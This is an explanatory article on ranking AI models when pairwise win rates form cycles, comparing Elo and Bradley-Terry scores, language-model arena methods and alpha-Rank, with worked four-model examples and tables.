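# Ranking AI models, attacks and defences when win rates are intransitive: Elo-style scores and evolutionary rankings

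## What are intransitive win rates, and what is a ranking for?

Win rates are intransitive when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. This matters in AI because developers now evaluate many systems by setting them against each other in pairs. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models, in which two models answer the same prompt and a person or another language model chooses the answer they prefer. A leaderboard then combines many such results into one list.

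If the results contain a circle, no list can agree with all of them, so any leaderboard involves a compromise. Two families of methods compromise in different ways. Most language-model leaderboards use Elo-style scores, which descend from the chess rating system and assign each competitor a single number. Evolutionary rankings, the best known of which is α-Rank, treat the competitors as strategies in an evolving population and rank them by the share of time the population spends on each in the long run.

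### Win rates, cycles and the top cycle

Elo-style scores and evolutionary rankings both start from a win-rate matrix, a table of how often each competitor beats each of the others. The table below is an example with four invented models. Each row shows one model's win rate against the model named at the top of each column, and the last column shows the row's average.

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | average |
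|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 45% | 90% | 63.3% |
| B | 45% | – | 55% | 70% | 56.7% |
| C | 55% | 45% | – | 60% | 53.3% |
| D | 10% | 30% | 40% | – | 26.7% |

The two cells for any pair add up to 100%. A common convention counts a tie as half a win for each side. One competitor "beats" another if it wins more than half the time, which is the usage in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018). The graph of who beats whom has a dot for each model and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair. Here the arrows run from A to B, from B to C, from C to A, and from each of these three to D. The graph leaves out the margins, so D's 10% against A and its 40% against C both become losses.

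A cycle is a chain of majority wins that returns to its start, like A–B–C–A. Win rates without any cycle are transitive, meaning that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X also beats Z. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) place real games on a spectrum between full transitivity and a single cycle through every player. The four models fall between these extremes because A, B and C form a cycle, but D loses to everyone and so belongs to none.

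If every pair has met and no pair is exactly level, checking the competitors three at a time is enough to find out whether a table contains a cycle. This works because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes. Suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W. If Y beats W, then W, X and Y form a cycle; if W beats Y, then W, Y and Z do. The same argument reduces any longer cycle to one of three. The four models make four trios, and only A, B and C form a cycle.

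Transitivity is a fairly weak condition. Suppose X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time. Transitivity requires only that X beat Z more than half the time. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) lists stricter grades: the moderate one would require at least 60% and the strong one at least 70%. Additivity, which Elo-style scores assume, is stricter still because it fixes X's win rate against Z exactly. Win rates are additive if each competitor can be given a single score so that the log-odds of one beating another (the logarithm of wins per loss) always equal the difference between their scores. The odds then multiply along the chain, 1.5 times 2.33, so X must beat Z 3.5 times for every loss, or about 78% of the time.

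A table of results can be free of cycles and still fit no set of single scores. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, by Singh and Davidov, shows this with average margins of victory. Suppose X beats Y by 2 points, Y beats Z by 2 and X beats Z by 1. If margins were additive, X would beat Z by 4. The actual margins are the sum of an orderly part (1, 1 and 2) and a circular part that adds a point to each of the first two margins and subtracts one from the third. These results contain no cycle because X still beats Z. A cycle appears only when the circular part has more than twice the weight of the orderly part.

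A competitor that beats every other is the Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied majority voting. The four models have no Condorcet winner because A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B. If A won 55% of its matches against C instead of 45%, A would be the Condorcet winner and there would be no cycle. Without a Condorcet winner, the nearest substitute is the top cycle, the smallest non-empty group whose members all beat everyone outside it. In the example, the top cycle is A, B and C. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2019) gives an equivalent test: a member of the top cycle can reach every other competitor along a path of wins. B loses to A but can reach it through C, because B beats C and C beats A. D can't reach anyone because it beats nobody. The top cycle is a cautious answer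 and sometimes doesn't narrow the field. If coin flips decide every arrow in a large graph, the top cycle almost always includes everyone.

### Where cycles come from

Some cycles reflect how particular competitors match up. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) discusses three Go programs: an AlphaGo variant with a network that evaluates positions, another with a network that proposes moves, and an older rival called Zen. The position-evaluating variant beat the move-proposing one 70% of the time, the move-proposing variant beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the position-evaluating variant 60% of the time. A plausible general mechanism, which *Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes for preferences, is that items have several aspects and different aspects prevail in different comparisons. A style of play that exploits one opponent's weakness may not help against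 another opponent.

Other cycles arise from pooling judgements that are each consistent, which is known as Condorcet's voting paradox. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) recounts Condorcet's own example, in which sixty voters choose among three options. The first beats the second by 33 votes to 27, the second beats the third by 42 to 18, and the third beats the first by 35 to 25. The majorities can form a cycle even if every voter has a consistent order of preference, because a different set of voters makes up each majority.

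*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) builds an evaluation framework that treats each task as a voter with its own ranking of the systems. If prompts are treated as voters in the same way, the cycle among A, B and C could arise even when a judge ranks the three models consistently on every prompt. If the order is A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B on 65% of prompts, each equally often, and one of the three reversed orders on the other 35%, again equally often, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on 55% of prompts. A 1953 theorem of McGarvey's, which Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein prove in a few lines in *Tournament Solutions*, shows that consistent voters can generate any graph of majority wins, and that twelve voters are enough for four models. We therefore cannot tell from the graph alone whether a cycle comes from the match-ups or from the mix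 of prompts.

Chance is the remaining source, and it is a serious one when competitors are close. If three identical models play an odd number of matches per pair, the three pairwise results have eight equally likely combinations. Two of these are cycles, so a quarter of such trials will show a meaningless cycle. Playing more matches shrinks the margins but does not lower that fraction. Chance can also hide a real cycle. With 100 matches per pair, the true 55% cycle among A, B and C would appear in the sample only a little more than half the time. Busa-Fekete and colleagues treat one competitor as confidently beating another only when the whole error bar around the estimated win rate is above 50%. Reducing the usual 95% margin of error to five percentage points takes nearly 400 matches per pair, and an estimate of 55% would then barely qualify.

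Work on language-model judges also uses "intransitive" for contradictions that involve ties. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, include the case where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie, even though this case contains no cycle of majority wins. A judge that cannot tell close answers apart will produce such results even when the models have a clear order. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that this type dominated the non-transitive results of every judge it tested. A reported rate of intransitivity may therefore include few cycles.

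What a ranking can achieve depends on what causes the cycle. Young distinguishes two views of disagreement among voters: they may be making mistakes about a true order, in which case the task is to estimate that order, or they may hold different values, in which case the task is to find a fair compromise. Cycles due to chance fit the first view, and cycles due to a mixed set of prompts fit the second reasonably well. The cycle among the Go programs fits neither. If Zen really does beat one variant and lose to the other, there is no true order to estimate.

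### Four jobs for a ranking

People use rankings to predict the next match, pick one model, order the whole field, or find the competitor that does best against its toughest opponent. When win rates are additive, one list serves all four purposes, since the competitor with the highest score beats every other and has both the best average and the best worst case. When win rates contain a cycle, one list may not be enough, because the competitor with the best average can lose to another or have a poorer worst case.

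The win-rate matrix is the best guide for predicting results if there are enough matches to fill it. Any strict order of the four models gets at least one of the six pairings wrong. The order by average win rate, A-B-C-D, gets A against C wrong. The orders B-C-A-D and C-A-B-D also get five pairings right, so the number of correct pairings gives no reason to prefer one of the three. The error in A-B-C-D is small, because A still beats C 45% of the time. It would be much larger with margins like those of the Go programs.

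The best model to pick depends on which opponents it will face. Against an opponent drawn with equal probability from the other three, A does best, at 63.3%. That advantage comes entirely from D, since without D the remaining three models would each average 50%. A team whose only serious competitor already uses A should pick C, the only model that beats A. Counting how many opponents each model beats does not settle the choice, because A, B and C each beat two.

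Even when there is a Condorcet winner, another option can be a reasonable choice. In another of Condorcet's examples that Young discusses, 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so he is the Condorcet winner. But Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12, and collects 109 votes across his two contests to Peter's 101. Condorcet thought it absurd to put Paul first, arguing that votes about Jack have no bearing on Peter against Paul. That argument is reasonable if the choice is only between Peter and Paul, but someone who expects to meet Jack half the time would reasonably want Paul.

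Ranking the whole field demands more than naming a winner, and social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision, has separate terms for rules that do each. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that even when a true order exists, if voters sometimes err, the rule that finds the most likely full ranking is not always the one that best identifies the single best option. In the four-model example, everyone can agree that D comes last. A, B and C are symmetrical among themselves, so only their records against D can separate them. A reader who cares about beating weak opponents reliably will accept A-B-C-D, while a reader who cares about the contest at the top has grounds only for a three-way tie.

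A ranking can also be used to find the model that does best against its worst opponent. A, B and C each win only 45% against their worst opponent, so none is safer than the others. Picking one of the three at random, each a third of the time, is safer because it wins exactly 50% against each of them and about 73% against D. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) calls such a mixture a von Neumann winner, meaning that no single rival beats it more than half the time. The best choice for this purpose is therefore a set of proportions, which a leaderboard with one name on top cannot show.

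These differences also appear outside invented examples. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) computed several kinds of winner on a collection of preference matrices. In 99.94% of cases, the von Neumann mixture included at least one of the competitors that beat the most opponents, but it included one with the best average win rate in only 77.66%. A claim that one model is "better" than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the job.

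### Attacks against defences

In security testing, the most dangerous opponent is often the one that matters. A red team attacks and a blue team defends. For language models, the red team might write prompts meant to draw out forbidden answers, while the blue team supplies filters or extra training to prevent them. The results form a table with a row for each attack and a column for each defence. Each cell holds an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which that attack beats that defence. Attacks never play other attacks, so two attacks can be compared only through the defences both have faced. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same structural distinction between tables of agents against agents and tables of agents against tasks. A cycle of three cannot occur, and the shortest possible cycle has four steps: attack 1 beats defence 1, which stops attack 2, which beats defence 2, which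 stops attack 1. The 50% mark also loses much of its meaning, because a model that wins 10% of its matches is poor, but an attack that succeeds 10% of the time may be a grave problem for whoever runs the defence.

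## What do Elo-style scores assume, and what do they report when there is a cycle?

An Elo-style score reduces a competitor's row of the win-rate matrix to one number. The difference between two scores gives a predicted win rate, so the scores provide a prediction for every pair, including pairs that have never met. If the win rates contain a cycle, some of these predictions must be wrong. Which ones are wrong, and by how much, depends on how often each pair played.

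### The Elo update and the Bradley-Terry model

Arpad Elo devised his system for chess. Each player has a rating, and before a match between A and B the system computes A's expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%. After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where E is A's expected score and S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K sets how far one result can move a rating. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives its usual range as 10 to 40. With K at 32, a player with an expected score of 77% gains about 7 points for a win and drops about 25 for a loss.

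The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve but fits all the matches together. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang and colleagues recount. Each competitor has a positive strength, and

P(X beats Y) = X's strength / (X's strength + Y's strength)

The odds of X beating Y are then the ratio of their strengths. If a competitor's score is the logarithm of its strength, the log-odds are the difference between two scores. Fitting the model means finding the scores that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability of the results that actually occurred:

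L = product over all pairs of P(X beats Y)^(X's wins over Y) × P(Y beats X)^(Y's wins over X)

Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Multiplying natural-log scores by about 174 turns them into Elo points.

Match-by-match Elo updates and the batch fit target the same ratings. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove this for fixed win rates and a fixed schedule of matches that links all the players. Exactly one set of ratings gives every player an expected change of zero, and it is the maximum-likelihood fit, even when the win rates contain cycles. Elo scores keep fluctuating around this set because each new result moves them by an amount that depends on K. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that the match-by-match score therefore never converges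 to the true score, while the batch fit does if a true score exists.

The practical drawback of the match-by-match version is that the order of the matches affects the result. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this effect by running Elo over 10,000 random orderings of the same matches. They did this twice, and the two runs still ranked the same two models differently.

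### How language-model arenas compute their scores

Arena, also known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, began in 2023 and asks visitors to choose between the answers of two models. It adopted Bradley-Terry in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). The open-source package behind its leaderboards, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, fits a Bradley-Terry model, though people still call the results "Elo scores". The package can also account for features of the answers, such as their style. When Arena first controlled for length and style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models of the time.

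According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the fit has weighted battles inversely to how frequently they appear since July 2025, so that heavily sampled models do not dominate. In May 2026 Arena began counting battles that interrupt ordinary chats and added two terms to correct for a preference for the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier turns. These terms shift the predicted log-odds of a battle, but neither can represent one model being especially good against another. Arena's leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, differs by also using behavioural signals such as file downloads and retries.

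Specialist arenas also use Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 clinician preferences among 12 models and computed both sets of ratings, which had a correlation of 0.95.

### Log-odds add along any chain

One score per model is enough only if indirect comparisons agree with direct ones. Under Bradley-Terry they always agree, because multiplying the odds along a chain of comparisons (or adding the log-odds) cancels the strengths of the models in between. Every chain from X to Z therefore gives the same odds of X beating Z.

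Fang and colleagues point out that a table for n competitors has n(n−1)/2 free win rates, while Bradley-Terry has n−1 free scores. For 129 language models, that is 8,256 win rates compared with 128 scores. Bradley-Terry also lets a leaderboard compare two models that were never matched directly, through opponents they share.

In the four-model example from the previous section, the chains disagree. A win rate of 55% corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. A is therefore 35 points above B, B is 35 above C, and C is 35 above A, which puts A 105 points above itself. Additivity requires the total around any loop to be zero. The chains from A to D disagree as well:

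| chain | implied lead of A over D, in Elo points |
|---|---|
| A–D (direct) | 382 |
| A–B–D | 182 |
| A–B–C–D | 140 |
| A–C–B–D | 77 |
| A–C–D | 36 |

A fitted score has to settle on one figure for this lead.

### The fitted scores of the four models

Suppose every pair plays the same number of games and the results match the table of win rates. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives A about 207 points, B 170, C 151 and D 0. These scores imply the following win rates:

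| pair | actual | predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 55% |
| A against C | 45% | 58% |
| A against D | 90% | 77% |
| B against C | 55% | 53% |
| B against D | 70% | 73% |
| C against D | 60% | 70% |

The fit predicts that C wins 42% of its games against A, but C wins 55%. More games would not correct this error, since the fit already uses the exact win rates.

Maximizing the likelihood makes each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so the errors in each model's row cancel. The Elo update has the same balance at the fitted ratings. With K at 32, A loses an average of 4.2 points per game against C, because it wins less often than its rating predicts. It gains an average of 4.3 per game against D, where it wins more often than predicted, and loses 0.1 against B. These changes cancel, so A's rating tends to stay where it is.

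In a balanced round robin, the same condition means that ranking models by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. Adding half a win to each model's total, for an imaginary game against itself, doesn't change the order. Each model's wins per round must then equal the sum of its predicted win rates against every model on the list, including itself. That sum depends only on the model's own score and rises with it, so a model with more wins always has a higher score. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that the order by score matches the order by average win rate whenever the chance that two models are paired is the product of how often each appears.

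A averages 1.90 wins per round of games, B 1.70, C 1.60 and D 0.80. As with the average win rates, only the results against D separate the top three. If A's win rate against D fell to 65%, B would lead, even though the win rates among A, B and C would be unchanged.

### The match schedule can change the winner

If A and C meet ten times as often as any other pair, with every win rate unchanged, C moves to first place with about 189 points. A falls from 207 to about 170, level with B, while D stays at 0. A drops because it now plays most of its games against C, the one model that beats it.

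A plays B and D as often as C does, so whichever of A and C has more wins gets the higher score. If A and C play each other w times for every game each other pair plays, A wins 1.45 + 0.45w games and C wins 1.05 + 0.55w. The totals are equal at w = 4, and C has the higher score when w is greater than 4.

Hamilton and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the log-odds are not additive: at least two schedules then lead to different final scores. Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect everyone, so that a single chain joins any two players. The scores then reproduce each result along the chain exactly. For the four models, three such schedules are enough to put a different member of the cycle on top each time:

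| pairs that play | scores | order |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D | A 140, B 105, C 70, D 0 | A-B-C-D |
| B–C, C–A, A–D | B 451, C 417, A 382, D 0 | B-C-A-D |
| C–A, A–B, B–D | C 217, A 182, B 147, D 0 | C-A-B-D |

Real schedules are less extreme but far from even. In the Arena data that Daynauth and colleagues studied, the number of matches per model ranged from 954 to 30,416. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between opponents' ratings in their Arena data, so strong models tended to meet other strong models.

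Arena uses reweighting to address this problem. If the weights gave every pair of the four models equal influence, the scores would return to 207, 170, 151 and 0. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities Arena sets. That claim is reasonable if each model has a true score. When the log-odds do not add, no true score exists independently of a schedule, and weighting can at most recover the scores that one chosen schedule would have produced. An even schedule is a sensible convention, but the scores it produces still depend on which models are on the list, as D's influence shows. Weights also cannot supply results for pairs that never met, and Arena acknowledges that they widen its confidence intervals.

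### Scores can mislead without any cycle

Bertrand and colleagues show that Elo scores can rank players in the wrong order even when win rates are transitive. In one case of their three-player example, A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, and the only order consistent with the results is A-B-C. In a balanced round robin, however, B averages 1.39 wins and A averages 1.02. The fitted scores are about 200 for B, 108 for A and 0 for C, which implies that B beats A 63% of the time, although the actual rate is 49%.

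The same failure can occur with smaller margins. If A beats both of the others with probability g and B beats C with probability d, the totals are 2g for A and 1 − g + d for B. B passes A when d exceeds 3g − 1. With g at 51%, B needs to beat C a little more than 53% of the time, and with g at 60% it needs more than 80%. If A wins more than two thirds of its games against each opponent, B cannot catch up. The failure therefore mainly affects narrow Condorcet winners, which are likely to be common near the top of a close leaderboard. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer scoring method, is designed to avoid it.

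B is still the better choice against an opponent drawn at random, like Paul in Condorcet's example of the 81 voters. The score is wrong only for someone who wants to predict how A will do against B, or to find the model that no other model beats.

Bertrand and colleagues' remedy is to give each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. The log-odds of one player beating another are the difference in their strengths multiplied by both of their consistencies. If all consistencies are positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, but a player with low consistency has results close to even against everybody. One solution that fits the example exactly gives A a strength of 2.2 and a consistency of 0.018, B a strength of 1.1 and a consistency of 2, and C a strength of 0 and a consistency of 1. A therefore ranks first but wins narrowly. If the table has a cycle, positive consistencies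 cannot reproduce who beats whom, so strength no longer gives an order.

Bertrand and colleagues tested this by hiding 20% of the entries in win-rate tables from a range of games and predicting them. Their method, disc decomposition, had a lower average error than Elo across those games, with the largest gains in strongly cyclic ones such as Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields. On tables of pure noise, its extra numbers only overfitted. In data from human play, the method found a fully transitive structure among elite online chess players, for pairs with more than 80 games, and a less transitive one among StarCraft professionals, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

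An uneven schedule can distort Elo scores more than narrow margins can. Tang and colleagues construct five players, numbered from best to worst, in which a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. With an even schedule and unlimited data, Elo would recover the right order. But suppose the only pairings are 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 3–5. Player 3 beats player 5 99% of the time, player 4 beats player 5 only 51% of the time, and player 2 beats player 4 70% of the time. Elo then compares players 2 and 3 only through their results against players 4 and 5, and puts player 3 about 640 points above player 2, although player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of their games.

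In a simulation of 10,000 games, the confidence intervals for players 2 and 3 were far apart but in the wrong order, so they gave no sign of the error. Such an interval measures how much the score might change with another sample of games from the same schedule. It doesn't measure whether one score per player fits the results. The same limit applies to the "rank spread" that Arena now prints beside each model's rank, which is the range of places the model could occupy given all the models' confidence intervals.

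### What a misspecified score still does well

Elo-style scores can be useful even when they are wrong about particular pairs, because the fitted scores always reproduce each competitor's total wins over the schedule of matches used to fit them. If a competitor faces a similar mix of opponents in future, the scores will forecast its overall performance correctly.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the wrong assumption affects results in practice. They used seven datasets from games and sports and one of 1.49 million Arena votes. They first checked whether Bradley-Terry holds by splitting each dataset in half at random, fitting scores on one half, and testing whether extra predictors built from that half improved a Bradley-Terry fit on the other. If the model were true, the extra predictors could help only by chance. The test rejected Bradley-Terry on all eight datasets. This is evidence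 against additivity but not of cycles, and with so many matches the test can reject the model over even a small departure.

Next they compared forecasts. Each method predicted every match from the matches before it, and its score was minus the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual result, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.693 per match. Glicko and TrueSkill, like Elo, rate each player with one main number, but they also track how uncertain that number is. The "vector" method gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles. The "pairwise" method uses only the two players' past results against each other.

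| dataset | games per player | Elo | best of Elo, Glicko, TrueSkill | vector | pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.569 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
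| Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

On the six datasets with the fewest games per player, some one-number rating did best, although plain Elo did clearly worse than the vector method on Go. The richer methods did better on Hearthstone, and all the methods were practically tied on Arena.

Their explanation splits the penalty into the penalty that the best fixed parameters would have incurred in hindsight, which is high if the model is wrong, and regret, the extra penalty from having to learn those parameters along the way. The Elo update is a step of gradient descent on the penalty, which is convex, so a standard theorem bounds its regret however the results are generated, even if there are cycles or skills change. With N players, T matches and a K that shrinks at the right rate, the average regret is at most a constant times the square root of N/T. Richer models have a lower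 penalty in hindsight but more parameters to learn, and the vector method's penalty is not convex, so it has no such guarantee.

Simulations supported this account. Tang and colleagues generated 100,000 games from transitive but non-additive win rates, once among 1,000 players and once among 100. Elo did well in the larger group, where each player had few games, but the richer methods could overtake it in the smaller one. In the real data, this happened at roughly a thousand matches per player. A method's accuracy in ordering pairs of players correlated closely with its accuracy in predicting their matches.

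On Arena, the best vector model in hindsight was barely better than the best single scores, even though language-model arenas have few competitors and very many votes, the conditions in which richer models should help. Departures from additivity in those votes therefore have little effect on the average forecast. Accuracy averaged over all pairs can still be high when one match between top competitors is badly predicted.

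Daynauth and colleagues compared Elo and Bradley-Terry on 244,978 Arena match-ups among 57 language models. They took trios in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. Bradley-Terry kept it in 77% of trios and Elo in 68%. As they describe it, the first model did not have to beat the third, so some of the failures may be cycles, which no ranking could have kept. They also held back a quarter of the matches and scored each method's predicted numbers of wins against the actual numbers, with 1 being perfect. Elo scored 0.90 and Bradley-Terry 0.82.

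That gap is surprising because both procedures are meant to estimate the same scores. Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley-Terry's weaker result to the uneven schedule. On a balanced set of 2,858 matches among 11 models, the two methods tied at 0.87. They still advise against Elo for language models because its results depend too much on K and on match order. For large, uneven datasets they prefer Glicko, which treats the ratings of models with few games as less certain. But Glicko also gives each model a single rating, so it cannot represent a cycle.

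## How does α-Rank turn win rates into a ranking?

α-Rank takes a different approach and does not fit a score to each model at all. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, proposed it for comparing game-playing agents such as versions of AlphaGo. It starts from an imaginary population in which every individual uses the same model. Occasionally one individual tries another model, and if that model does better, the others may copy it until the whole population has switched. A model's score is the share of time that the population spends on it in the long run.

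The population is only a device for computing the ranking, but it has a rough counterpart in practice. Two competing teams that keep switching to whichever model beats the other's current choice would cycle through A, C and B indefinitely. α-Rank measures how much time such a process spends on each model.

### How one mutant takes over

Suppose 50 individuals all use B, and one of them switches to A. This individual is the mutant, and the others are residents. At each step two random individuals play each other, and the first may copy the second's model. The chance of copying follows a logistic curve, the same shape that Elo uses for expected scores:

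P(copy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

The payoffs are win rates. If A wins 55% of its games against B and B wins 45%, the difference is 0.10. The ranking intensity, α, sets how strongly this difference affects copying. At α = 0 the difference has no effect, and a B user who meets an A user copies them with a probability of 50%. The probability rises to 52.5% at α = 1 and 73% at α = 10, and at α = 100 the B user almost always copies.

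The number of A users then goes up or down one at a time until it reaches 0 or 50. Let d be the mutant's payoff minus the resident's. However many mutants there are, a step down is e^(−αd) times as likely as a step up. The problem is therefore the same as that of a gambler who starts with one chip, plays every bet at the same odds, and stops when broke or in possession of all the chips. The chance that the mutant's model takes over a population of m individuals is the fixation probability:

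ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd) + e^(−2αd) + … + e^(−(m−1)αd)) = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd))

If d is zero, every term in the sum equals 1 and ρ is 1/m, or 2% in a population of 50. The table shows the fixation probabilities for the four models with α = 1 and m = 50.

| residents use | mutant A | mutant B | mutant C | mutant D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.07% | 9.6% | under 0.001% |
| B | 9.6% | – | 0.07% | under 0.001% |
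| C | 0.07% | 9.6% | – | 0.001% |
| D | 55% | 33% | 18% | – |

Small advantages accumulate over a takeover. A's lead over B raises the chance that a single copying decision favours A only from 50% to 52.5%, yet A is 134 times as likely to replace B as B is to replace A. In general this ratio is e^((m−1)αd), so a larger population size m increases A's advantage in the same way as a larger α.

### Why mutations have to be rare

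With four models, a population of 50 can have 23,426 different compositions. α-Rank avoids tracking most of them by assuming that mutations are extremely rare. Each mutant's model then takes over the whole population or dies out before the next mutant appears, so the population never contains more than two models and nearly always contains only one. That leaves four states to track, one for each model.

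This step relies on a 2006 theorem by Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof about imitation with small mutation rates. As the mutation rate approaches zero, the long-run behaviour of the full process approaches that of a much simpler process, which jumps between uniform populations with chances given by the fixation probabilities. In 2016, Veller and Hayward treated games in which the players have different roles. The logistic copying rule also comes from earlier research on evolution in finite populations. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), which uses the same assumption for language-model agents, calls the small-mutation limit the field's "standard reference baseline". In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) cite several papers in which the approximation also works well for mutation rates above the strict limit.

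Omidshafiei and colleagues mainly added a theory of what the ranking means when α is large, and the idea of using it to evaluate AI agents.

### From takeovers to long-run shares

The jumps between uniform populations form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. With n models, each of the n − 1 models not in use is equally likely to supply the next mutant. The chance of moving from X to Y is therefore

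P(X to Y) = (fixation probability of a Y mutant among X residents) / (n − 1)

and the population otherwise stays with X. At α = 1, a population that uses A moves to C with a probability of 3.2% per mutation and to B with 0.02%. About 31 mutants appear on average before one replaces A. A population that uses D is much less secure and moves to another model 35% of the time.

These probabilities make up the transition matrix. Its stationary distribution is the set of shares, adding up to 100%, at which the flow into each model equals the flow out of it. For any finite α, every fixation probability is above zero, so the population can eventually move from any model to any other. The stationary distribution is therefore unique and doesn't depend on the starting model.

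The remaining choice is α. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend a sweep, which means starting with a small value and raising it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. For the four models, with 50 individuals, the sweep gives these shares:

| α | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 27.3% | 26.1% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| 0.1 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 28.9% | 3.8% |
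| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | under 0.001% |

At α = 0.1 the order is A-B-C-D, as it is by Elo-style score, and for the same reason. A does best against D, so it replaces D most often and D almost never replaces it. At α = 1 the population almost never uses D, so results against D stop mattering and A, B and C tie, with D last. Someone who stopped the sweep at 0.1 would therefore publish a strict order instead of the three-way tie at the end.

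Whether a value of α is large depends on the scale of the payoffs, because α always multiplies a payoff difference. If the win rates entered the formula as percentages instead of fractions, α = 0.01 would have the same effect as α = 1 does here. Close contests also need a larger α than lopsided ones before the results of the sweep stabilise.

### Which models survive when α is large

When α is very large, a better mutant almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does. The ranking then depends only on who beats whom, not by how much, so a 51% win rate has the same effect as a 99% one.

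Omidshafiei and colleagues describe this pattern with a response graph. For a single population, this is the graph of who beats whom with the arrows reversed, so that they run from loser to winner and show where the population can move. If two models are exactly level, there is an arrow in each direction. Following the arrows eventually leads to a sink component, a group of models that no arrows lead out of and within which every model can be reached from every other. In the four-model graph, arrows lead from D to A, B and C, but none lead back, so the sink component is A, B and C.

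A win-rate matrix without exact ties has only one sink component. If there were two, some model in one would beat some model in the other, so the population could leave the losing model's component. The single sink component is the top cycle, and each of its members has a positive share. Models outside it are "transient": the population eventually leaves them and does not return. A Condorcet winner forms a sink component by itself, so at large α it gets the whole distribution, even if its wins are narrow.

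The shares within a larger sink component need not be equal. At very large α, and without ties, they satisfy a simple rule: a model's share, multiplied by the number of models that beat it, equals the combined share of the models that it beats. Suppose D won 60% of its games against C instead of 40%. All four models would then belong to the top cycle:

| model | beats | loses to | share |
|---|---|---|---|
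| A | B, D | C | 40% |
| B | C, D | A | 30% |
| C | A | B, D | 20% |
| D | C | A, B | 10% |

A and B have the same number of wins, as do C and D, but α-Rank gives the models in each pair different ranks. A ranks above B because only C can replace A, and the population uses C 20% of the time, whereas A can replace B, and the population uses A 40% of the time. A model therefore ranks higher if it loses only to opponents that the population rarely uses.

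A Markov-Conley chain is the Markov chain restricted to one sink component. From each state, all switches that improve the payoff are equally likely, and switches between equal payoffs are less likely. The α-Rank chain behaves this way at infinite α, with switches between equal payoffs less likely by a factor of m. "Conley" refers to Charles Conley, who proved that any dynamical system can be split into parts where its motion keeps recurring and a remainder from which it drifts towards those parts.

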